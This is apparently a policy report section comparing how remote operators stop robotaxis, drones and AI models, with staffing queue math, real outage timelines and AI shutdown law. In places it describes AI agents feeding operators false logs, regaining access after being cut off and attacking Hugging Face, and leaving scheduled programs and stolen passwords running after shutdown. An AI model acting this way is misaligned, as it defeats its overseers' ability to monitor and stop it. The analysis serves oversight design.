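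A remotely driven car without such a system has fewer options. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated what would happen if such a car lost its connection in city traffic and immediately braked to a standstill. They took about 186,000 starting situations, each with one vehicle following another, from drone recordings of traffic on a straight city road, and varied how long the driver behind took to react.

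| Reaction time of the driver behind | Share of simulated stops ending in a rear-end collision | The same with the car in front braking half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65–86% | 37–83% |

The ranges reflect two different models of how the driver behind brakes. Brettin and colleagues emphasize that these are not real-world crash rates, because the simulation does not account for how often a connection fails or how often somebody is following closely. It also assumes that the driver behind brakes fairly gently in an emergency. The columns are still useful to compare. Braking gently protects the people behind, but the car then travels farther with nobody in control and may hit something ahead.

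A German regulation on remote driving requires a system, separate from automatic emergency braking, for reaching a minimal risk condition. According to Brettin and colleagues, the regulation does not specify what that system must be able to do.

A stopped car can also obstruct traffic and put people at risk without hitting anything. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such incidents. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly obstructed traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car away by hand.

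These incidents come from news reports and public hearings, which rarely cover the many stops that went well, so we can't use them to estimate how often a safe stop turns into a hazard. They do show that a car can block an ambulance while meeting the definition of a minimal risk condition under both the EU regulation and California's rules.

### When a drone loses its link

A drone with several rotors can hover only until its battery runs low, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. Manufacturers therefore program a sequence of responses to a lost command link. Typically the drone waits briefly for the connection to return, then flies at a preset height to its starting point or another landing site. If it can't get that far, it lands where it is.

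Flight termination is the last resort. The drone shuts off its motors or otherwise forces itself down, sometimes under a parachute, because a fall in a known area is less dangerous than a flight into an airport's airspace or over a crowd. EU product rules for class C6 drones, which are intended for some flights beyond the pilot's sight, require a way to end the flight that does not depend on the automatic flight controls. This method must force the drone to descend and prevent it from flying horizontally under power.

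A drone flying at 15 meters per second covers 150 meters in ten seconds. If the edge of its permitted area is 100 meters ahead, a coordinator who takes ten seconds to respond will be too late, so the drone must turn back or terminate the flight by itself. A termination command sent over the command link also won't reach the drone if that link has failed. Operators can use a separate radio link or let the drone trigger the termination automatically, though an automatic trigger may bring down a drone that was about to recover.

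The right response depends on what is below and around the drone. Landing at once is fine over a field but not over a highway. Returning to the depot works for one drone, but if a mobile network fails and 50 drones head for the same landing pad, they may have to queue in the air while their batteries run down. An operator can avoid this by assigning each drone its own alternative landing site, but has to do so before the flight.

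### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic officer said at least 100 were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, though online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

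Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. Lu called customer service repeatedly but got no answer. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. Its doors would open, but Lu stayed inside because of heavy traffic nearby.

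Other passengers reached someone but got little help. One person stuck on an expressway for nearly two hours got through to customer service after more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). Information Age (2026) quotes another who was still stranded on an overpass among trucks after 90 minutes, though the company had said on every call that it had sent a specialist.

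Police blamed a system failure. Baidu had not publicly explained the cause in detail by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's return. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that the cars' driving software was less likely to have failed than their connection to the company's central system. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, states as fact that the cars lost this connection, and adds that the loss triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were.

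If this is right, each car did what its programmers intended, and the result was still dangerous. A single car stopped in a lane is a nuisance that remote staff can usually resolve. In Wuhan, the failure that stopped the cars probably also kept remote staff from moving them, so the company had to send people through traffic that its own cars were blocking. During San Francisco's outage, however, most of Waymo's cars could still reach an assistant and eventually drove on.

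Zhu argued that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Lu's car did eventually leave the main carriageway, which suggests that at least some of the cars could still move. A car with working sensors and brakes needs no remote help to drive slowly to the next exit or hard shoulder, if its designers have allowed it to do so without a connection.

The Chinese government suspended new licenses for level 4 vehicles and required local governments to improve their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). It was allowing them again by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan's outskirts in August. A draft of a mandatory national standard, finished in June, would require cars to handle an unstable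 connection or a failure of remote assistance on their own, according to 数智研究社. This is a better rule than only requiring cars to stop, though its effect will depend heavily on the tests they have to pass.

### Safe waiting for an AI system

An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can also cause harm if it stops partway through. Suppose a hospital uses one to move patient records to a new database. If someone halts it midway, some records may exist in both databases and others in neither, and a doctor who looks up a patient's allergies may find nothing.

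Database engineers already have a partial solution called a transaction, which is a group of changes that either all take effect or all get canceled. An agent could wait safely if it finished or undid its current group of changes, started nothing new, released any files it had locked, and recorded where it had stopped. The developer would need to build these steps into the agent's tools, because a misbehaving model may not follow an instruction to take them.

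A person has to approve actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, paying a supplier or deleting the only backup, before the agent takes them, much as a Waymo assistant confirms that a car may cross a dark intersection. Waiting for approval slows the agent, so companies will want to require it only for actions that could do real harm.

An agent that acts every two seconds completes five actions while a person takes ten seconds to respond, and 150 if the person takes five minutes. Stopping fast-moving harm therefore requires an automatic control. A payment system could refuse any transfer above a set amount, or a monitoring program could suspend an agent that starts reading files unrelated to its task. A person could then take several minutes to decide what to do next.

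Waiting may be harmful if the agent is protecting something. An agent blocking an attack on a company's network can't pause without letting the attacker in, so a person or a simpler program has to take over first.

The safe state for a service that hospitals or utilities depend on is a reduced version that keeps the essential work going. A hospital might return to paper forms, which can work for a few hours if the staff have practiced. A water utility whose pumps follow a model's forecasts could hold them at their last setting, but only until demand changes. These customers know how long they can manage without the model, but the developer usually doesn't. Developers could ask their most important customers and use the answers to plan the order of a shutdown.

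If one model serves thousands of organizations, shutting it down sends all of them to their backups at once. Many may have chosen the same backup provider, which could then become overloaded. The disruption would then spread, much as the stopped cars in Wuhan blocked the roads that rescuers needed.

However, a developer may not have time for an orderly handover if the model is dangerous. If the model is breaking into other companies' computers, the attack continues during any notice period given to customers. The developer could partly resolve this conflict by cutting the model's access to outside systems at once but letting it answer hospital staff for another hour. That would be safe only if the danger came from the model's use of tools and not from its answers.

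### What the legal deadlines measure

Few of the laws and bills compared here set a time in seconds or minutes, and in those that do, the timed period ends before the danger has ended.

| Rule | When the clock starts | What must happen | What has no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, emergency line | An official calls | Someone answers within 30 seconds | Moving the car |
| California, area order | An official sends the order | The company instructs its fleet within 2 minutes | The last car leaving the area |
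| Germany, technical supervisor | The car stops in a minimal risk condition | The supervisor contacts passengers "without delay" | Clearing the road |
| Japan, remote supervisor | The monitoring equipment fails | The supervisor immediately acts to end automated operation | Removing the stopped vehicle |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | The company receives an order | The company confirms compliance "as soon as practicable" | The shutdown itself |
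| EU AI Act, Article 14 (postponed) | Someone uses the stop button | The system halts in a safe state | The halt |

A call in Wuhan shows that a company can answer a passenger quickly and still be slow to intervene. A passenger's car had stopped, and a message on the screen said staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes no one had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, and an employee answered in a little over ten seconds, according to FintecDaily. That is well within California's 30-second limit, although the limit covers calls from emergency officials, not passengers. The employee explained that there was a network fault, said staff were on their way and offered a refund. The passenger got out and left before anyone arrived.

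In terms of the six delays, the call had only brought the problem to an employee's attention. The employee still had to understand the scene, choose a remedy and get the car to carry it out, and apparently couldn't do the last of these.

A regulator could instead measure the time from when a car stops in a traffic lane until the lane is clear. Cars already record their positions and speeds, so companies could calculate this time without extra equipment. A rule based on it would need exceptions, for example when police order a car to stay put or fire engines box it in. The measurement would also include the ten minutes the passenger in Wuhan waited before anybody picked up the phone.

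## How many remote staff are enough

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. China requires at least one safety officer for every three driverless taxis. Neither ratio shows how long a stopped car will wait for an answer, because the wait also depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each request takes. One person could look after hundreds of cars that each asked once a day, but couldn't keep up with three that each needed 30 seconds of help every minute.

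### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can handle. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple formula for it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003):

$$N = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

NT is the neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. IT is the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get the machine working acceptably again. The 1 stands for the machine the person is currently dealing with.

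A drone that flies by itself for 90 seconds and then needs a 30-second instruction has a fan-out of 90/30 + 1, or 4. A car that needs 30 seconds of help once an hour drives itself for the other 3,570 seconds, so its fan-out is 3,570/30 + 1, or 120.

The formula assumes that only one machine needs help at a time, but two cars may need it at once, and one of them then has to wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting time to the formula, which lowers the number of machines per person.

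The formula also treats the interaction time as fixed, however many machines a person supervises. Someone who has watched one drone for ten minutes can answer a question about it almost at once, but someone who has just switched from another drone must first look around. The formula also gives a car blocking an ambulance the same weight as a car that needs help with a question about a parked truck.

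### A queue with invented numbers

Call centers have a better tool, the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who worked out the mathematics for telephone exchanges a century ago. It gives the chance that a new request finds everybody busy:

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}$$

Here c is the number of staff and a is the load, the number of people the requests would keep constantly busy. The chance that a request waits longer than t is this result multiplied by $e^{-(c-a)t/s}$, where s is the average time it takes to handle a request.

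Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles on the road, each vehicle makes one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. These numbers are invented, since no company has published its own. The requests add up to 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 8.33 people constantly busy.

| Staff on duty | Vehicles per person | Requests that wait | Requests that wait over 10 seconds | Average wait for all requests |
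|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 111 | 76% | 61% | 34 seconds |
| 10 | 100 | 49% | 28% | 9 seconds |
| 12 | 83 | 18% | 5% | 1.4 seconds |
| 14 | 71 | 5% | 1% | 0.3 seconds |

A company that relied on the fan-out of 120 would hire nine people. They could barely handle the workload, and three-quarters of the vehicles would have to wait. Hiring three more people would cut the average wait from 34 seconds to less than two.

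The same ratio can also give very different results depending on fleet size. A company with 250 of these vehicles and three assistants has 83 vehicles per person, the same as the company with 1,000 vehicles and 12 assistants. But 48% of its requests have to wait, and the average wait is 16 seconds. In a small team, two slow requests tie up most of the staff. A large company therefore loses some of its advantage if it divides its staff into groups that can't do each other's work.

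With 12 people, the company can keep up as long as requests take less than 43 seconds on average. If they take longer, for example because the scenes are more confusing than usual, the queue grows even with the same fleet and staff.

Now suppose something makes the vehicles request help three times as often. They make 3,000 requests an hour, but 12 people can answer only 1,440, so the queue at first grows by 26 vehicles a minute. Growth then slows because waiting vehicles make no new requests. About 200 vehicles are waiting after ten minutes. If the surge continues, the queue levels off at about half the fleet, and each vehicle waits more than 20 minutes. Even if the surge ends after ten minutes, the staff need more than 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

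Erlang C works only if the staff can keep up with requests on average, and it assumes that requests arrive independently. That assumption is reasonable on an ordinary afternoon, when one car meets a moving van and another meets a closed lane. But in a power cut, a storm or a street festival, many cars meet the same problem together. Erlang C can't describe that situation, because the average number of requests per hour is then a poor guide to how many will arrive in the next minute.

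### How busy a person can be

With 12 people on duty in the invented example, each is busy 69% of the time. There is some evidence that people need the remaining time free. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles to look after. With 16, the participants performed significantly worse and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance falls markedly once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. The limit may be less strict for cars, which can stop and wait as missiles can't, but a company that keeps its assistants busy 95% of the time should expect mistakes as well as queues.

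Drone studies reach very different staffing numbers because their participants do different jobs. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) reports an experiment in which 12 participants controlled one, two or four simulated drones. Software that asked for the person's consent before each action had clear advantages over manual control and over software that acted unless the person objected. Waymo's cars asked for consent in much the same way at dark traffic signals. But a machine that needs consent has to wait for it, so a design that works well with four drones can produce a long queue with several hundred cars.

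At the other extreme, Julie Adams and colleagues studied US military field exercises in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* One commander directed more than 100 drones and ground robots by giving tasks to whole groups. The commander's estimated workload exceeded the overload threshold, but only briefly. This is encouraging for a company that wants to order its whole fleet out of an area, but much less relevant when a hundred cars each need an answer about a different intersection.

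A regulator therefore can't apply one study's safe number of drones per person to another company's aircraft. The 70% limit probably transfers more easily, because a company can measure how busy its staff are whatever their job is.

### The San Francisco queue

The power cut of December 20, 2025 shows how simultaneous demand on remote staff affects a real fleet. Waymo described the evening in its filing with the utilities regulator. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency prepared with the police, fire and emergency management departments.

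| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark. Waymo's cars handle them without notable trouble for several hours. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down. |
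| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is holding up an ambulance. |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again about the ambulance. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak. |

On average, each Waymo car in the affected area made about two stops of two minutes or more. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned several cars. In seven incidents a stopped Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. The agency believes its staff recorded only some of the incidents because they were busy with the emergency.

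Waymo's explanation, a backlog of confirmation requests, is consistent with a rough calculation. The company has not published the number of requests or the number of assistants on duty that evening, so outsiders cannot calculate how many assistants would have been enough. February's figure allows a rough estimate. If all 829 cars in the affected area had asked for confirmation at the same moment, and 70 assistants had ignored every other city and spent 30 seconds on each request, the last car would have waited about six minutes. By then, many of the first cars would have reached another dark signal and might have asked again.

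Some cars also blocked others. Bryant Walker Smith saw this in pictures of the blackout. He wrote for Stanford CIS, a research center on internet law, that the company might have had to free particular cars before others could move. An assistant who handles one request at a time and can't see the whole street may tell a car to proceed while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. In that case, having one person coordinate the cars on the street helps more than adding assistants.

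The peak in reports came after Waymo had suspended its service. People may have waited before calling. But a backlog takes time to clear, and cars without passengers still had to park or drive back through the same dark intersections. The company sent them back to its depots in waves, which would have spread out the requests.

Callers to the telephone line for first responders also had to wait. SFMTA reports that dispatchers' 31 calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, an average of five minutes each, and that they spent most of this time on hold. Meanwhile, 911 operators were receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day. SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the surge in requests from cars for the slow answers on this line too. If so, the two services either shared staff or depended on each other, and the surge made the line harder to reach when the city most needed it.

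The telephone line had also failed before. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes during an emergency on June 8, 2025, without an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after a text message from the mayor. Waymo called the December outage a novel challenge, which is a fair description of what the cars faced but a less convincing explanation for the telephone line's failure.

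### More staff or fewer requests

Most of the changes Waymo announced reduce demand for remote help or let the company react sooner. It tells cars when a region has lost power, and it now gets an automatic alert when requests about dead signals surge. In December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. In the invented example, a company that acted after ten minutes would have about 200 vehicles waiting, compared with nearly 490 after 55 minutes.

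SFCTA reports that Waymo also gave its emergency line staff more training and created a kind of triage, so that urgent problems no longer wait behind minor ones. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond faster.

There is a good case for reducing the number of requests before adding staff. The company in the example would need 30 people instead of 12 to handle three times as many requests with the same quality of service, and most of the extra 18 would have nothing to do on a normal day. Changing the software so that cars send fewer unnecessary requests costs far less and works for every car at once.

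However, the fix for dark signals doesn't address other hazards. After an earthquake, cars would meet rubble, closed bridges and people walking in the road, and would presumably request remote help with all of them. A map of power outages would not help Waymo if the power stayed on.

A company can also reduce the number of cars. Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, calls in more staff, transfers work to another center or makes fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of cars protects against any surge, even an unforeseen one, as long as the company acts early. In the example, a company whose vehicles request help three times as often would have to take two-thirds of them off the road to bring the load back to normal. Several hundred vehicles can't all park within a few minutes, and some will need help to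 do so.

Waymo could combine these methods by keeping enough staff for a bad day, taking cars off the road when requests rise above a set level, and reserving a few people for emergency calls. The last step would cost little, and it would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone.

### What companies disclose

Calculating whether a fleet has enough remote staff takes at least four numbers: vehicles on the road, staff on duty, requests per hour and time per request. In February and March 2026, seven companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), answered Senator Edward J. Markey's questions about remote assistance by letter. None disclosed how often its vehicles request remote assistance, which is the first finding in the report by Markey's office. Only Waymo gave the number of staff on duty.

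| Company | Remote staff on duty | Where they work | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 worldwide | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Staggered, typically nine hours |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Not disclosed; employs "a relatively small number" | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | Not disclosed | Las Vegas | Not disclosed |
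| Nuro | Not disclosed | United States | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Austin and Palo Alto | Typically 7.5 hours of active work |
| Zoox | Not disclosed | Several US centers | Not disclosed |

The ratio of 43 cars per assistant is Waymo's fleet divided by its staff on duty, although Waymo told Markey that its actual operator-to-vehicle ratios were confidential. Some cars are always charging or parked, so each assistant covers fewer active cars than that. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, the 70 assistants on duty could answer 3.5 requests per trip in an average hour. That seems ample for ordinary days, but trips cluster in the evening and at weekends, and a citywide problem can multiply the requests.

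Waymo gave some hints about the missing numbers. The average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds", including both the network delay and the assistant's work. Most requests need no answer because the car resolves the problem itself first. The number of requests per mile has also fallen as the software has improved. This suggests that the service copes well on normal days, but an hour of long waits in one city would barely change an average for the whole year. Motional was similarly selective. It reported that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but we can't tell from these percentages whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

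Each of Waymo's 70 assistants can take only the types of request they are certified for. The 70 include a special team, based entirely in the United States, that deals with collisions, police and towing. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines, so at most about 35 people, and probably far fewer, can do the work that a disaster would create. As in the example with three assistants, this smaller group will run short first.

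Markey's office objects to the overseas staff because they do not need US driver's licenses and may be subject to foreign laws on data. California allows this arrangement, and its DMV confirmed to a legislative committee that a foreign license is valid for remote staff, according to the California State Assembly. Two more sites help the service withstand the failure of a center, since Waymo automatically moves that center's work elsewhere, but only if the other centers have spare staff.

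No newer staffing figure is public, although the fleet has changed quickly. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that Waymo had 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer assistants per car because its cars need help less often, and it may be right. A regulator could check this by asking Waymo for the number of requests and the longest waits each month, without learning how the software works.

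Missy Cummings, who worked on the missile experiment and is now at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. A fixed ratio of remote staff to vehicles would be the easiest rule to write, but a limit on waiting times would also hold a company accountable on days when its remote staff can't keep up.

### Who is on call at an AI developer

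The number of machines per person matters much less for shutting down a hosted AI model. One command can stop every copy on the developer's servers, so a company with a billion users needs no more people to give that command than a company with a thousand. But someone authorized to give it has to be awake and reachable.

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. If a full shutdown needs two people's approval, the number doubles. Software companies usually have engineers take turns being on call at home instead. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book about how Google runs its services, gives typical response times of five minutes for the most urgent services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. It recommends at least eight engineers for an on-call team at a single site.

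But those engineers' job is to keep a service running. The person on call at 3 a.m. may know how to switch off a model but lack permission to stop a product that earns millions of dollars a day. They then have to wake an executive, who has to understand the problem before deciding. A written list of shutdown conditions, like the one SB 1047 would have required, avoids this delay only if the person on call is allowed to act on it. That person will sometimes be wrong, so the company would also have to promise not to punish honest mistakes.

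Reviewing warnings takes more people, because the work grows with use. Suppose customers give a developer's AI agents ten million tasks a day, and a monitoring program flags one in 100,000 for a person to examine. Examining those 100 warnings at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours a day, which could be handled by having one person on duty at all times. If a new version of the model triggers ten times as many warnings, the developer needs seven people on duty at all times. These numbers are invented too, but the risk of a sudden surge is real, because a developer may update every copy of a model on the same day. A dangerous case could then be delayed behind hundreds of false alarms.

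The AI Kill Switch Act would not require a developer to have anyone on duty. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, goes a little further. Signatories commit to making clear who is responsible for managing the most serious risks and to giving those people enough resources. The code does not set on-call hours or a response time for a shutdown.

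Company policies have been somewhat more specific about emergencies. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to develop procedures for pausing training and restricting access to a deployed model in a safety emergency, and to practice them in exercises. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group advised the company's leadership, which made the final decisions. That works for a planned release, when there is time to meet. Neither company promised in these documents that someone with the authority to stop a model would always be on duty, or set a response time for that person.

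## Whether a command to stop has the intended effect

A trained person can send a command to stop in time and still fail to end the danger. The person may have misread the situation, the command may not reach every running copy of an AI model, or stopping may itself cause harm.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, is still looking for the probable cause. Its preliminary account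 is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The right answer was yes, because the bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms on the driver's side, which faces oncoming traffic. The morning was clear, but NTSB does not describe what the assistant's screen showed, so the signals may not have been visible in the images. Three vehicles had just passed in a lane between the car and the bus and could have briefly hidden the signals. A fourth had passed on the car's other side, and an assistant who saw all this traffic moving might have concluded that the bus wasn't loading. But even a poor image would have shown a large vehicle at the curb, and at 7:55 on a Monday morning that was a good reason to wait.

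The question may have contributed because it combines two things, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" doesn't show which one the assistant doubted. Two separate questions, each with "I can't tell" as a possible answer, would be safer. A wrong "Yes" delays an empty car for a minute, but a wrong "No" can send it toward children crossing the road. Waymo could therefore require a second assistant to agree before a car passes something that its software suspects is a school bus.

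Companies say that their software rejects dangerous advice, but it didn't in this case. Any system that relies on human help to resolve uncertainty has this weakness, because a car that can't detect whether the signals are on has little basis for overruling a person who says they are off.

The wrong remote answer was only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. In December 2025, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix the problem with a software update. In November 2026, NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NTSB's account describes a remote answer in only one incident, so the software may well be the larger problem.

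Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week (Education Week, 2026), but judging the remote assistants would require knowing how many questions they answer and how many they get wrong. The companies would not tell Senator Markey's office how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot work out an error rate. Even a low rate could matter, because if assistants answered 100,000 questions a week and got one in 10,000 wrong, ten cars a week would act on a wrong answer.

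Remote staff also get things right. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in the same Michigan town called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries. The car had already stopped by itself, so the assistant had time to think.

Staff at an AI developer also risk misreading the situation, and they can't look at a camera image. They rely on logs and alerts, which a capable model might falsify, so an engineer could read them correctly and still make the wrong decision. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that gives its operator false logs for weeks.

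### How far a command reaches

A car or drone is a single object, and a person nearby can see when it has stopped. A popular AI model runs as many copies at once, in several data centers and sometimes on other companies' platforms, so the developer has to reach all of them to stop the model.

The US government's June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is the best public evidence that a command to stop can have the intended effect. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models late that day, Fortune (2026) reported, and left its other models running.

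The stop extended to Anthropic's partners. Amazon's cloud business was offering Fable 5 through its own Bedrock service and the Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Both lost the model at the same time as Microsoft's Azure Foundry and GitHub Copilot, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026).

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would return to Anthropic's own products on July 1 and to the three big cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". The difference in timing suggests that each platform has its own controls. If so, a complete shutdown requires several companies to act, and any that is slow or hard to reach will keep serving the model.

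The three broad actions in the AI Kill Switch Act (ending user access, stopping inference and shutting down) also differ in what they leave running. The bill does not define a shutdown, so the last row below describes a thorough one.

| Action | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End user access | Customers' use of the model | The developer's own use, including tests and internal agents |
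| Stop inference | All output from the copies that the command reaches | Ordinary programs that an agent has already started; copies elsewhere |
| Shut down | The service, once staff have removed the model from the servers and blocked anyone from restarting it | Stored parameters; copies elsewhere |

Ending user access is the right response when customers are the danger, for example because criminals have found a way around the model's safeguards, but it does not stop an agent that the developer itself is running. Stopping inference halts that agent too, but not the effects of its work. A program that the agent wrote and scheduled to run every night will keep running without the model, and passwords it copied will still open the same accounts. Somebody has to find the program and passwords and cancel them separately, and if the accounts are at other companies, the developer has to ask those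 companies to do it.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, an unreleased research prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it, according to OpenAI (2026). This is close to a thorough shutdown. The bill would make a company preserve a model's parameters, which investigators need, but the company could later restart the model from them, and a thief could steal them. Encryption reduces the risk from theft.

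### Copies that the developer can't stop

Some customers run a closed model on servers they choose. In a scenario Colgan and colleagues describe, a firm licenses such a model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. The license governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the agent or its servers, so the developer cannot shut the agent down when it starts breaking into hospitals and utilities.

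The authorities could then turn to the data center's operator, but if the operator refused or could not be reached, the authorities would need a court order, which takes time. They might also try to cut the network connections, but they would have to reach every one of the many private companies involved. Colgan and colleagues consider cutting the electricity the last and weakest option. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power, and no US official could lawfully cut the supply quickly. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to find.

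With an open-weight model, the developer usually doesn't know who has a copy. A downloaded copy works without a connection to the developer, and its owner can modify it, pass it on and ignore any later version. Deleting the original file from the developer's website has no effect on copies that people have already saved. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A cloud company, for instance, could refuse to run a particular model on its servers, though it could not stop people from running the model on their own machines.

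Any decision about whether to allow an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication. A law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy would effectively ban publishing the weights. A law covering only the copies a developer controls, as SB 1047 would have, leaves all other copies running. Legislators can reasonably choose either, but they shouldn't describe the second as a way to stop the model.

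There is also a good argument for models that nobody can withdraw. While investigating the July attack, Hugging Face tried two of Anthropic's models, which refused to analyze records containing real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A defender with its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that a vendor or government will switch the model off during an emergency.

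### When anybody noticed the July 2026 incident

The models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, which could have stopped them without anyone else's help but did not know what they were doing. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes the dates of events inside OpenAI from a talk the company gave in August. The dates of the activity at Hugging Face come from the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

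| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | Agents cause an outage on an internal OpenAI system. OpenAI cuts off the access they were using. |
| 8 | Agents are active on that system again. |
| 9 | The activity against Hugging Face begins. |
| About 11 | Hugging Face notices it. |
| 13 | The activity at Hugging Face ends. |
| 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
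| 19 | OpenAI identifies the attack on its own systems and starts investigating. |
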